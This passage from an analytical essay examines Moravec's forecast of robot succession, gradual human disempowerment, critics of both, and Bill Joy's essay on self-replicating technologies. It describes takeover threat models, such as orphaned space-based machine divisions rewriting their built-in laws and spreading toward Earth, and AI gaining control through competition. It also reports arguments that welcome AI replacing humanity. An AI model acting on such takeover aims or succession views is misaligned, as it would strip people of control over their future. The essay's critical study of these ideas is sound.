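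Moravec then described how these protections could fail without any company breaking a rule. A company goes out of business and leaves its research division in space, unsupervised. The result, he said, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". According to the 1993 essay, the abandoned division would still have its built-in laws, but they would rarely apply, and it would gradually rewrite them.

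Several of the protections would add to the danger. High taxes on hazardous facilities would push research into space. Anti-trust rules would preserve the competition that would bankrupt some of the parent companies. Exile would send the people most eager to outgrow human limits into space, with money to get started.

An obvious fix is a clause telling a division to shut down when its parent company fails, since Moravec expected law-abiding companies to be willing to die for the law. Suppose 1,000 companies keep divisions in space, and 2 per cent of them fail each year and are replaced by new ones. Each year 20 divisions would lose their parent. If 99 per cent of those divisions obeyed the clause, one would survive every five years on average. Even one could be enough to defeat the protection, because a seed colony can build copies of itself.

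Machines in space could develop at their own pace and would soon outstrip those on Earth. Moravec told Platt he expected them to convert the local materials into machinery, use all the available solar energy, and spread towards Earth. Eventually they would want the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", because people would not know what was happening to them.

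The reason he gave supports "swift" better than "painless", because a takeover that nobody understood might be quick and still hurt people a great deal. Displacement through rising prices, which Moravec described in *Robot*, would probably be neither swift nor painless.

It is also unclear how badly the Exes would need the Earth. The planet receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so as a group they would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But that light carries about 174,000 terawatts, some 8,700 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy, and a small Ex with few other resources would gain enormously by taking it. The Earth would be safe only if every Ex left it alone or something stopped those that did not. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses to cover planetary defence, but the defenders would be taxed, regulated companies in an economy that he expected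 to develop more slowly than the one in space.

### Losing influence without an invasion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that could arrive much sooner. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers. Once AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, these systems no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases have less influence over them.

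The losses could reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please them than to please its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues thought firms and governments would hand over work and decisions to AI because those that did would outperform those that did not, so no AI would have to plan the process.

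In Moravec's long retirement, people are already no longer useful and must rely on votes and purchases. Companies steer their customers, which is a small-scale version of what Kulveit and colleagues feared for culture as a whole. Ownership might not help much either, since the robot companies in *Robot* would be, as The Futurist put it, "owned only nominally by people".

The two accounts differ most in what has to go wrong for people to lose control. Kulveit and colleagues' account needed no self-reproducing machines, space colonies or orphaned divisions, and each AI could be doing what its owner asked. It did rely on competition, as did Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* that societies that automate outgrow those that do not. But the competitors are firms, states and ideas, so people could lose control during the retirement, before any machines came back from space.

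Moravec's favourite example of that retirement was Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where he thought the population lived well on the work of others. Foreign workers paid with oil money played the part of the robots, and citizens received free health care, education and undemanding government jobs. He thought the main threat to this stability came from poorer neighbours.

These countries show that a state can look after its citizens for decades without depending much on their labour. But ruling families hold most of the power in all three, and oil wealth may be part of the reason. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. A government with oil money has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can spend more on patronage and police. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor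 Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect on democracy.

If Ross is right, the oil states are a poor model for Moravec. Moravec's pensioners depend on the vote to collect the tax, keep robots from voting and correct the built-in laws. A comfortable population that had lost its political power could not repair any of these protections if they failed.

### What critics answer

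*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues among these replies. It is a set of rough notes from a critic who spent a couple of days on the question. The critic accepted that people would stop earning wages but pointed out that some would still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AIs earn wages, rapid copying may drive those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. If they still earn more than that, governments can "easily" tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people.

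On this view, a few people would probably gain extreme wealth and power, but humans would stay in charge. The critic could not see how the leaders of the dominant countries and AI companies would lose control if their AI did what they wanted. There would be only a few dozen of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. The critic guessed that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

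Companies could move to avoid a tax on AI income, as they could with Moravec's tax, and the money would reach people only if the government still wanted to share it. Failure would also do more harm than it does now, because someone who loses a pension today can often find work or turn to relatives who have jobs.

Formal control can also outlast real control. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* see this as a model for human ownership of machines. But British kings noticed that they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that leading politicians had invited. This favours the critic's view that powerful people would see the danger and resist, although they might not win.

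In the same notes, the critic tries to make a stronger version of the argument, imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power gives its users an advantage, so people adopt it and then form beliefs that justify it. Some come to think that an AI should be allowed to spend part of its resources on worthless projects of its own, because nobody has the right to judge those projects. More careful people deploy less AI, start fewer companies, and own a shrinking share of the economy.

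The critic found this argument more convincing than expected. It resembles Moravec's argument about machines that expand fastest, except that the competing lineages are groups of human owners and their habits. This argument still assumes that people will fail to coordinate for a long time despite visible damage, and that AI will stay misaligned while millions of capable AIs work on the problem.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that have accompanied earlier technologies. People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers and voters who expect AI to displace them may act long before it can. Jedlička calls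 a sudden break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

Moravec relied on one kind of resistance, since he expected voters to overrule a minority of hereditary owners and claim an income for themselves. After that, he thought prosperity would calm people so thoroughly that it would be hard to stir up hostility even against minorities. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt such a smooth course, but he claims only that the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, not that resistance would succeed. A conflict between states could even speed up the transfer of power to machines if each side thought it needed them to win. Resistance would be most effective early on, because a strike costs an employer very little once robots can do the work.

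## Whether replacement by robot descendants would be a loss

Moravec thought people should welcome intelligent machines even if every protection on Earth eventually failed. When Platt suggested in 1995 that the machines would bring about humanity's demise, Moravec replied that he did not consider it a demise. Platt reported that Moravec saw the robots as "a continuation of us", who would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does for its parents.

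The succession view holds that it can be acceptable or good for machine descendants to replace people. Moravec never laid out the argument for it step by step, but it seems to rest on five claims.

1. What matters in people is a pattern of memories, skills and culture, whatever material carries it.
2. Machines that learn from people will carry that pattern on.
3. Children replace their parents in every generation, and nobody thinks this a tragedy.
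4. Biological humanity will sooner or later meet a catastrophe it cannot survive.
5. Later minds could re-create the people who had died.

Moravec also had a strong taste for novelty. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera", and expected machines to have far more interesting stories. The machines' stories might be more interesting, but people who are fond of the human one have no reason to give it up for one they could not follow.

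### Patterns and people

Moravec objected that biological inheritance loses most of what people value in themselves. Relatives carry a dead person's genes, but Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that too many "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". A surgeon gives her son half her genes but none of the skill she spent forty years learning, whereas a machine could pass on all of it. In the New Yorker review *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) wrote that Moravec was in effect asking readers to fundamentally change how they classify living things.

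Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, was probably Moravec's fiercest critic. He called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf* and said that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Pörksen asked him to justify the comparison. Weizenbaum answered that the Nazis had made mass murder easier by describing Jews as vermin. He thought that describing people as information-processing machines, which a robot could replace, would likewise destroy respect for them and make their end seem bearable. He did not expect superior robots for many generations, if ever, and saw the danger in the picture of human beings that such books were already spreading.

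The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted to write human rights into the robot companies and pay everyone a pension. But Weizenbaum had a point about the claim that only the pattern matters, because anyone who fully accepts it should see no harm in destroying a person once a good copy exists.

Weizenbaum agreed that people process information, and objected only to the claim that they do nothing else. In the German original of the interview (Pörksen 2000, in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz*), he gives the example of a young man who feels a hand on his shoulder. The touch means one thing if he is sitting in a library after a quarrel with his girlfriend, and another if he is hiding from the police in a station waiting room. The example is weaker than Weizenbaum thought, because the young man's knowledge of the quarrel or the police is also information, and Moravec could include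 it in the pattern. The example would count against Moravec only if some part of the young man's experience were not information.

### Whether anyone would be there

The mathematician Roger Penrose made that objection in his February 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He complained that Moravec treated it as settled that a mind is a computation, so that any machine running the right program has one. He described two alternatives. The American philosopher John Searle held that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being aware of anything. Penrose himself believed that the brain uses physical processes that no present kind of computer can imitate, so computers would never really understand anything and would remain subservient.

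Moravec's forecast is false if Penrose is right, but if Searle is right it could come true, and what Penrose called "insentient robots" would rule the planet.

Penrose's position looks weaker than it once did. His main example of human understanding was mathematics, and by July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Moravec respected Penrose but said, in an interview reposted in Molloy's *Robots Rising* (2001), that Penrose had "grabbed the wrong end of the stick" about AI. Results like the Olympiad's do not affect Searle's position, because he allowed that a machine might perform as well as a person.

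In Searle's best-known argument, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, yet the person understands none of them. A computer also follows rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He repeated the argument in a 1999 review of Kurzweil's book. Moravec (1999) responded in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, where he called the argument "hoary" and blamed it on philosophers' intuitions that newer sciences of mind contradict.

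Computer scientists usually reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of rules, notes and clerk. The scale of the computation makes this more plausible than it first sounds. On Moravec's later estimate of the brain's computing power, a clerk carrying out one instruction a second would need about three million years to produce one second of thought. Few people have reliable intuitions about such a process. But the reply shows only that the system might understand, and Searle could still say that it might not.

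Moravec had a better argument, which he first put to a fellow high school student. If a surgeon replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and the person behaved normally throughout, at what point would the person's humanity disappear? In *Mind Children* he described a version in which a robot surgeon simulates a layer of a conscious patient's brain and gives the patient a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and moves to the next.

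Penrose found the passage horrific and objected that the patient might not notice when a small part of the brain stopped working. As the patient's conscious self shrank, less of it would be left to notice the loss. This is a serious flaw in the button test, because an accurate simulation would make the patient say "no difference" whether or not anyone was still feeling anything.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in 1995. If experience faded during the operation, at some stage a perfectly rational patient would have only faint experiences but sincerely describe bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers thought this so implausible that he concluded experience would probably survive. His reasoning is persuasive for a machine that copies the organisation of a particular brain. It applies much less well to Moravec's robot companies and Exes, because engineers,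 and later the machines themselves, would design them for purposes other than copying a brain.

Moravec had a very permissive view of consciousness. He asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed to be and claimed to be. A review of *Robot* in *Lingua Franca* described him as a panpsychist, someone who believes that consciousness is present in all matter. Panpsychism would remove the worry about unconscious robots, but if rocks are conscious too, the presence of some consciousness after people have gone would not show that any of it was worth having.

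In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with extraordinary technology and wealth but nobody who could benefit, which he called a "Disneyland without children". Moravec's five claims do not rule out this outcome, because machines could inherit culture, skill and memory without having any conscious experience. Someone who welcomes replacement and is 80 per cent sure that robots would be conscious is accepting a one in five chance of such a society.

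### Children and catastrophes

Moravec's claim that machines would learn from people has held up better than his critics expected. Today's language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and they use human concepts, jokes and arguments. They have inherited at least some human culture, although Joy thought the robots "would in no sense be our children". They inherit less than a child does, since developers then train them to do whatever earns a good score, and nobody knows how much the human writing shapes what a model will do when it has power.

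A larger problem with the comparison to children is that parents die whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's machines would cause the displacement. They would also displace the human children who would otherwise have been the next generation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked in 2013 how people would feel if they knew that everyone would live a normal lifespan but no more babies would be born. He argued that many would lose interest in projects such as cancer research and building institutions, because much of what people value depends on others coming after them. It is not obvious that robots would be those successors for most people.

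The argument from catastrophe is right about the very long run, but the natural dangers are small over the period that matters here. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated from how long humans have already survived that natural causes probably have less than a one in 87,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about 0.1 per cent a century. People therefore have plenty of time to prepare, and could build settlements in space or machines that protect them. Dangers that people create may be much greater, but they include Moravec's machines.

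His last claim, that the machines would bring people back, is the weakest. Moravec thought that powerful computers could trace atomic events backwards and reconstruct human society in every detail. He told Platt that this would take the machines very little effort, and that they were much more likely than biological children to resurrect anybody. Penrose called the idea "a total misconception", because nobody could know the present physical state accurately enough to run it backwards, however much computing power they had.

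Some of the information needed to reconstruct a dead person is also permanently out of reach. Light that reflected off someone in 1900 is now more than 120 light-years away, and no machine can overtake it. Written records would not fill the gap, since a million words of letters contain only about 50 million bits, a tiny fraction of the billion billion that Moravec allowed for a simulated person. Machines could invent the rest in many ways, producing different people who were all consistent with the letters.

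Even if the reconstruction were possible, the machines would have to want to do it. Moravec expected them to be interested in humans in the way that humans are interested in the origins of life. That kind of interest has led people to preserve fossils and records, but it has not stopped them from clearing the habitats of other species.

### Whether decency would last

Moravec's own views about selection make the question of what the machines would want especially difficult for him. If the Exes' constitutions evolve, people cannot count on the machines to keep the values they started with. If each revision preserved 99 per cent of what a constitution had inherited from people, only about 5 per cent would remain after 300 revisions.

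Moravec's answer was that decency pays, because Exes that cheated would run out of partners. But people would have little to offer as partners.

Suppose an Ex gains 1 unit a year from trade with the people of Earth and discounts the future by 2 per cent a year. Dealing honestly with them for ever is then worth about 50 units. If taking the Earth is worth 1,000, the Ex will leave it alone only if the damage to its reputation would exceed 950. That depends on whether the other Exes care how it treats people, and human firms rarely refuse to deal with a supplier for destroying animals' habitat.

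A stronger version of Moravec's answer is that any Ex might one day be the weaker party, so all of them would gain from a rule that protects the weak. Human societies have adopted such rules, partly for this reason. But Moravec also expected Exes to eat neighbours that fell behind, apparently without damaging their own reputations. The decency he described is honesty between useful partners, and it would not protect people who had stopped being useful.

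### Becoming the machines

People could avoid being replaced if they became the machines. Moravec left both possibilities open in 1993, when he wrote that humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. But the two outcomes are very different for the people involved, because someone who changes still exists afterwards.

Kurzweil did not think the difference between an upgraded human and a robot that has outgrown its makers mattered much. In Searle's summary of his book in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil expects people to become "software, not hardware" and asks what distinguishes the two. Kurzweil protested in the same magazine that the review attacked a caricature. On a panel published in Partisan Review, he described a future version of himself who remembers growing up in Queens, walking into a scanner and waking up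 in a machine. He added that the new Kurzweil would need a body, or he would soon be depressed.

If the scanner does no harm, the original Kurzweil also walks out, grows old and dies, and the existence of someone with his memories does not help him survive. Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery leaves no original behind, and neither does the gradual change that the computer designer Danny Hillis expected people to get used to. In a remark that Joy found in Kurzweil's book, Hillis said he was fond of his body but would take one of silicon if it let him live to 200.

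Merging is easier to defend than replacement, because each person could choose it. But that defense requires Searle to be wrong about downloaded minds. ImperialViolet (2002), a personal blog, quotes his warning that anyone who wants to be downloaded should wonder whether the resulting hardware would be conscious. Merging would not help people who refused it or could not afford it. Those who merged would still face the competition that Bostrom feared would leave no room for art, play and love.

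The idea is popular among some people now building AI. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told guests who worked in AI that their generation would be the last that needed to have children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. This is a guest's paraphrase, so the host may have put it more carefully.

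### Sutton and the present debate

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the best-known defender of the succession view today. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

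Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 why he expected control to pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could agree on a course and enforce it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Like Moravec's similar argument about rival societies, this one fails if the main powers can agree to stop. Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, that does not make it good.

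Sutton had separate reasons for welcoming replacement. He regarded the change from beings that reproduce to beings that someone designs as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, and thought people should be proud to have caused it. He also thought humanity's record was too poor to justify much fear of change. He believed we could choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring. But that choice would not affect whether the machines were conscious or cared about anybody.

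In the same interview, Sutton criticised language models for imitating people and argued that real intelligence would come from systems that learn from their own experience. He may be right, but such systems would take less from human culture than language models do, and so would resemble our children less.

Hanson has probably given the defenders their strongest reason. He argued in 2023 that human values would change enormously over the coming centuries even without AI, so people who fear machine descendants largely fear the future itself. Europeans of the year 1000 would find much of modern life appalling, and few people today think that their ancestors should have been able to prevent it. If a distant descendant is wise, happy and conscious, it seems arbitrary to object to what it is made of. The argument is less convincing about how far values could drift, because machines would lack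 what has limited the drift of human values. People have kept roughly the same bodies for some 300,000 years, and with them hunger, pain and love of their children.

Some defenders of replacement set conditions on the successor. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who held a gathering called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco in June 2025, wants an intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He requires it to be conscious and able to go on developing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree with him mainly about what kind of machines developers are likely to produce. They argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods would produce machines with strange and worthless goals.

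Other opponents have asked why the view spreads. Kulveit suggested in October 2025 that it appeals to people who are building something they think may be catastrophic, because it lets them regard the catastrophe as progress. This may well be true of some of them, but it does not show that the view is wrong.

The opponents' best argument is that replacement would be permanent, and nobody can yet test a machine for consciousness or keep its values stable. Waiting for such a test would sacrifice little, even by the defenders' standards. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of losing the future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Sutton could reply that nobody can impose a delay, but he would then be arguing that people cannot prevent succession, which is a much weaker claim than that they should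 welcome it.

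## How Bill Joy's Wired essay used the argument

Bill Joy had spent some 25 years building computers before he read Moravec, and he had never expected to worry about robots. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote much of the university's version of the Unix operating system, along with vi, a text editor that programmers still use. He then co-founded Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, where he became chief scientist and helped design three microprocessors. When his essay went on sale in March 2000, Markoff (2000) described him in a newspaper article as "an unlikely prophet" who was departing from the usual optimism of his industry.

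### From a hotel bar to a robot species

Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Ray Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. In the hotel bar afterwards, Kurzweil said people would become robots or fuse with them. John Searle, who was sitting with Joy, replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such ideas as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear an inventor he respected describe them as near. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

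The passage that troubled Joy most came from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, signed "FC". Kurzweil had quoted the passage and named Kaczynski only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The Washington Post printed the manifesto after Kaczynski threatened to kill someone with another bomb unless a newspaper did so, and after the attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publication.

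Kaczynski asked what would happen if machines could do everything better than people and were allowed to make their own decisions. Even if nobody surrendered power and no machine seized it, people would accept the machines' decisions because they brought better results. As society became more complicated, people would lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

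Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control. A tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else, and a more humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. He thought an elite of well-meaning liberals would look after people's needs and give them hobbies, which would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals".

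The argument about drift is plausible, but dependence does not always mean loss of control. A hospital depends on electricity, but it keeps a generator and employs people who understand the wiring. The outcome Kaczynski described requires that people keep neither a substitute for the machines nor the skill to overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues gave a better reason to expect that outcome, namely competition among firms and states.

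Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning. He gave the passage to friends and watched them find out who had written it. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

Joy compared Kaczynski's scenario to other unintended consequences, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics and mosquitoes that resist DDT. He blamed these on the complexity of the systems involved. Both examples are also cases of natural selection and could have introduced Moravec's argument well, but Joy did not use them that way.

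Joy came across Moravec's *Robot* at about the same time. He quoted the passage in which northern mammals eliminate the marsupials and robot industries price people out of the necessities of life, and called it "a textbook dystopia". He also found it surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski, but it supports Kaczynski's gloomy conclusion much more than his reasoning. Kaczynski described machines running society for people who can no longer run it themselves, whereas Moravec described robots competing with people for matter, energy and space. One can accept that people will become dependent on machines and still doubt that machines will bid up the price of food. Moravec's evidence about mammals is also poor.

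Joy then had dinner in Los Angeles with Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of the physical sciences he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because Kaczynski expected people to lose control through this same gradual adjustment.

Joy used computing power to estimate when the danger would arrive. Until 1999 he had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate by about 2010. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher then told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy explained in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* that it works much like ordinary electronics at a scale about three thousand times smaller. He now expected progress to continue for another 30 years, so that by 2030 people could build machines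 a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000.

A millionfold increase by 2030 is about 20 doublings, or one every eighteen months. Since a personal computer in 2000 ran at very roughly 1,000 MIPS, Joy's 2030 machine would run at a billion MIPS, ten times Moravec's later estimate for the human brain. Molecular electronics never became a commercial technology, but silicon chips kept improving and by the mid-2020s were within about a factor of ten of Joy's figure. His date may therefore turn out to be nearly right, although he was wrong about the technology that would provide the computing power.

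Joy thought intelligent robots would be possible by 2030, and wrote that from there it would be only "a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that can make evolved copies of themselves. He introduced this claim with George Dyson's suspicion that nature was on the side of the machines. Dyson's remark adds no evidence, and the step is larger than Joy thought because a factory needs so much to copy itself.

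Joy's own career gave him another reason for doubt. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, that software was fragile, and that engineers tend to overestimate their abilities. He concluded that a future of powerful machines would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. That is reasonable, but his experience also suggests that intelligent software might arrive long after computers are fast enough to run it.

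### Self-replication as the common danger

While thinking about these writers, Joy remembered *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist avenges the murder of his family by releasing a new disease. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. From here on, the essay focuses more on anything that can copy itself than on superior robots. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots of molecular size) share a danger that earlier technologies lacked, because a bomb explodes only once, while "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

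Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large facilities. Governments built most of these weapons, for military use. Joy expected that individuals or small groups could misuse GNR with "knowledge alone", without large facilities or rare materials. He therefore feared "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (KMD), in which self-replication would multiply the harm one person could do.

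Joy's claim about knowledge was too strong for his own time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it killed nobody because it used a harmless strain. Such an attack required practical skill as well as information. But Joy was writing about the coming decades, and better tools can reduce the skill a task requires.

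Joy's concern about genetic engineering was narrow. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care, and he worried mainly that somebody would create a plague by accident, in war or as an act of terrorism. An engineered plague is the best example of the common danger he described, since microbes already copy themselves and need no factory.

Joy also wondered whether self-replication might be more fundamental than people had thought, and so harder or even impossible to control. He cited a 1996 article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own production. The peptide does this by helping to join two ready-made halves, which chemists had to supply. It shows how simple a self-copying molecule can be, but it could not spread beyond the test tube because it cannot make those halves itself.

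### Gray goo

Joy's fears about nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized the subject. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build things by positioning atoms and molecules. In a later book that Drexler co-wrote, assemblers could make any product for no more than the cost of wood. Joy had enjoyed these ideas in the 1980s, and used to ask people to design a nanotechnological vampire, with extra credit for an antidote. Physicists then persuaded him that assemblers might never work. Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics changed his mind, and he reread the chapters on danger in *Engines of Creation* with dismay.

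Drexler's early plans relied on self-replication because an assembler is so small. An assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of carbon. But if it consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. Drexler pointed out that a population doubling at that rate would exceed 68 billion after ten hours and weigh a gram in less than 13 hours.

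The same arithmetic makes an accident frightening. In the passage Joy quoted, Drexler imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones and cover the Earth with inedible leaves. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything, spread "like blowing pollen" and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists named this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or sticky. The name emphasizes that something less interesting than crabgrass could still be superior in an evolutionary sense because it multiplied faster than everything else.

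That last point is a good reply to Moravec, although Joy did not use it against him. Moravec expected the machines that displaced people to be worthy heirs, but being better at gaining resources does not make a machine worth having. Gray goo, the extreme case, would compete successfully and have no other merit.

Speed alone would not produce such a disaster. Under good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's replicators, yet bacteria have not turned the world to dust in more than three billion years. They run out of food and get in each other's way, and other organisms eat them. A solid mass of replicators would also grow only at its surface. Drexler answered that artificial replicators might be tougher than anything alive, so that nothing in nature could eat or infect them. Even then, they would run short of food once they had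 used up whatever was near them.

Drexler later gave up the assumption that manufacturing needed loose replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be inherently safe. He still considered runaway replicators possible in theory, but in *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from other serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology.

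A company that can make its products in sealed factories has little reason to build a replicator that survives outdoors. Anyone who wanted one would have to build it deliberately and solve difficult problems that no customer was paying to solve. This considerably weakens Joy's case that gray goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident" in a profitable industry.

*Self-replicating machines and risk*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, goes further and calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging risk. This seems right as a general rule. A factory that could copy itself only from purified chemicals delivered by pipe could not replicate out of control, and a nuclear bomb can destroy a city without copying itself. Self-replication, Joy's common factor, is useful mainly for judging things that can copy themselves from materials they find in the open, and in 2000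 only living things could do that.

### Which of the dangers need selection

Joy's essay joins several dangers that work in different ways, and selection matters to only one of them.

| Danger | Joy's source | What it requires | Self-replication | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on machines | Kaczynski | Machines that decide better than people, and nobody able to take over | Not needed | Not needed |
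| Rule by an elite | Kaczynski | Machines that replace workers, under the control of a few people | Not needed | Not needed |
| Runaway copying | Drexler | A replicator that can feed itself in the open | Needed | Not needed |
| Deliberate misuse | Herbert's novel | Access to a dangerous technology, and a motive | Multiplies the harm | Not needed |
| Market displacement | Moravec | Superior competitors that want the resources people need | Machines must at least build more machines cheaply | Needed in the long run |

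A program can copy itself out of control without being intelligent or evolving. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet to thousands of machines, many of them running versions of Joy's Berkeley Unix. Morris had meant it to spread quietly, but it repeatedly copied itself onto the same computers until they slowed to a halt.

Market displacement depends only partly on selection. The owners of machines could raise the price of land just by being rich enough to outbid everyone else. Moravec needed selection to explain why owners who were content to leave people enough to live on would not last.

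Joy could therefore have dropped Moravec's evolutionary argument and kept most of his own warning. A reader who thinks robots will never form a species can still worry about an engineered plague or dependence on machines. Drexler's change of mind about replicators does not affect Moravec's forecast either, because robot companies do not have to be small or feed on plants.

The dangers also call for different remedies. Governments might prevent a plague by restricting access to certain organisms, but this would do nothing about an elite that owned all the robots. Dependence on machines would be especially hard to prohibit, because people would adopt each one for a good reason. Joy observed that great power and great danger could accumulate through "small, individually sensible advances".

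### What became of Moravec's protections and his welcome

Joy quoted Moravec at length and kept the parts that soften the argument. The passage includes the condition that the market must be completely free, and it ends with governments taxing the robots and supporting people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. However, Joy also copied the heading "The Short Run (Early 2000s)", which makes the passage look like a forecast of displacement within a few years. Moravec did not expect robots to match human abilities until the 2030s.

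Joy covered the other protections in a single sentence. He wrote that Moravec wanted laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice", and added Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in a footnote. He left out the companies that police each other, the anti-trust rules and the long retirement. He also quoted Moravec on how dangerous a human could be after becoming "an unbounded superintelligent robot", but did not mention Moravec's remedy, which was to make such people leave Earth.

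Joy left out space almost entirely, so robots in his version seem to go straight from the marketplace to human extinction. The omission probably hurt his own case more than Moravec's. Moravec had admitted to Platt, also in *Wired*, that his system of protections was unstable, and had described how abandoned research divisions in space might one day come back for the Earth. This would have given readers a much better reason for alarm than the story about marsupials.

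Joy wrote that, in Moravec's view, robots would "eventually succeed us" and humans "clearly face extinction". This is a fair summary of the forecast, since Moravec did expect biological people to disappear in the long run. But Joy left out that Moravec thought of the robots as descendants and was pleased. A reader's comment on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, supplied this missing view by quoting what seems to be the publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot*. The description presents intelligent machines as children whom people will want to see surpass them, and says that many people will choose to become machines themselves.

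Joy did respond to the idea of becoming machines. He thought that a person downloaded into a robot would probably not remain human in any sense that people now understand, and in this context he denied that robots would be "our children". He gave no argument about patterns, memory or consciousness, even though he had been sitting beside Searle when the subject came up. Many readers will share his reaction, but he did not address Moravec's reasons for thinking otherwise.

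### The case for relinquishment

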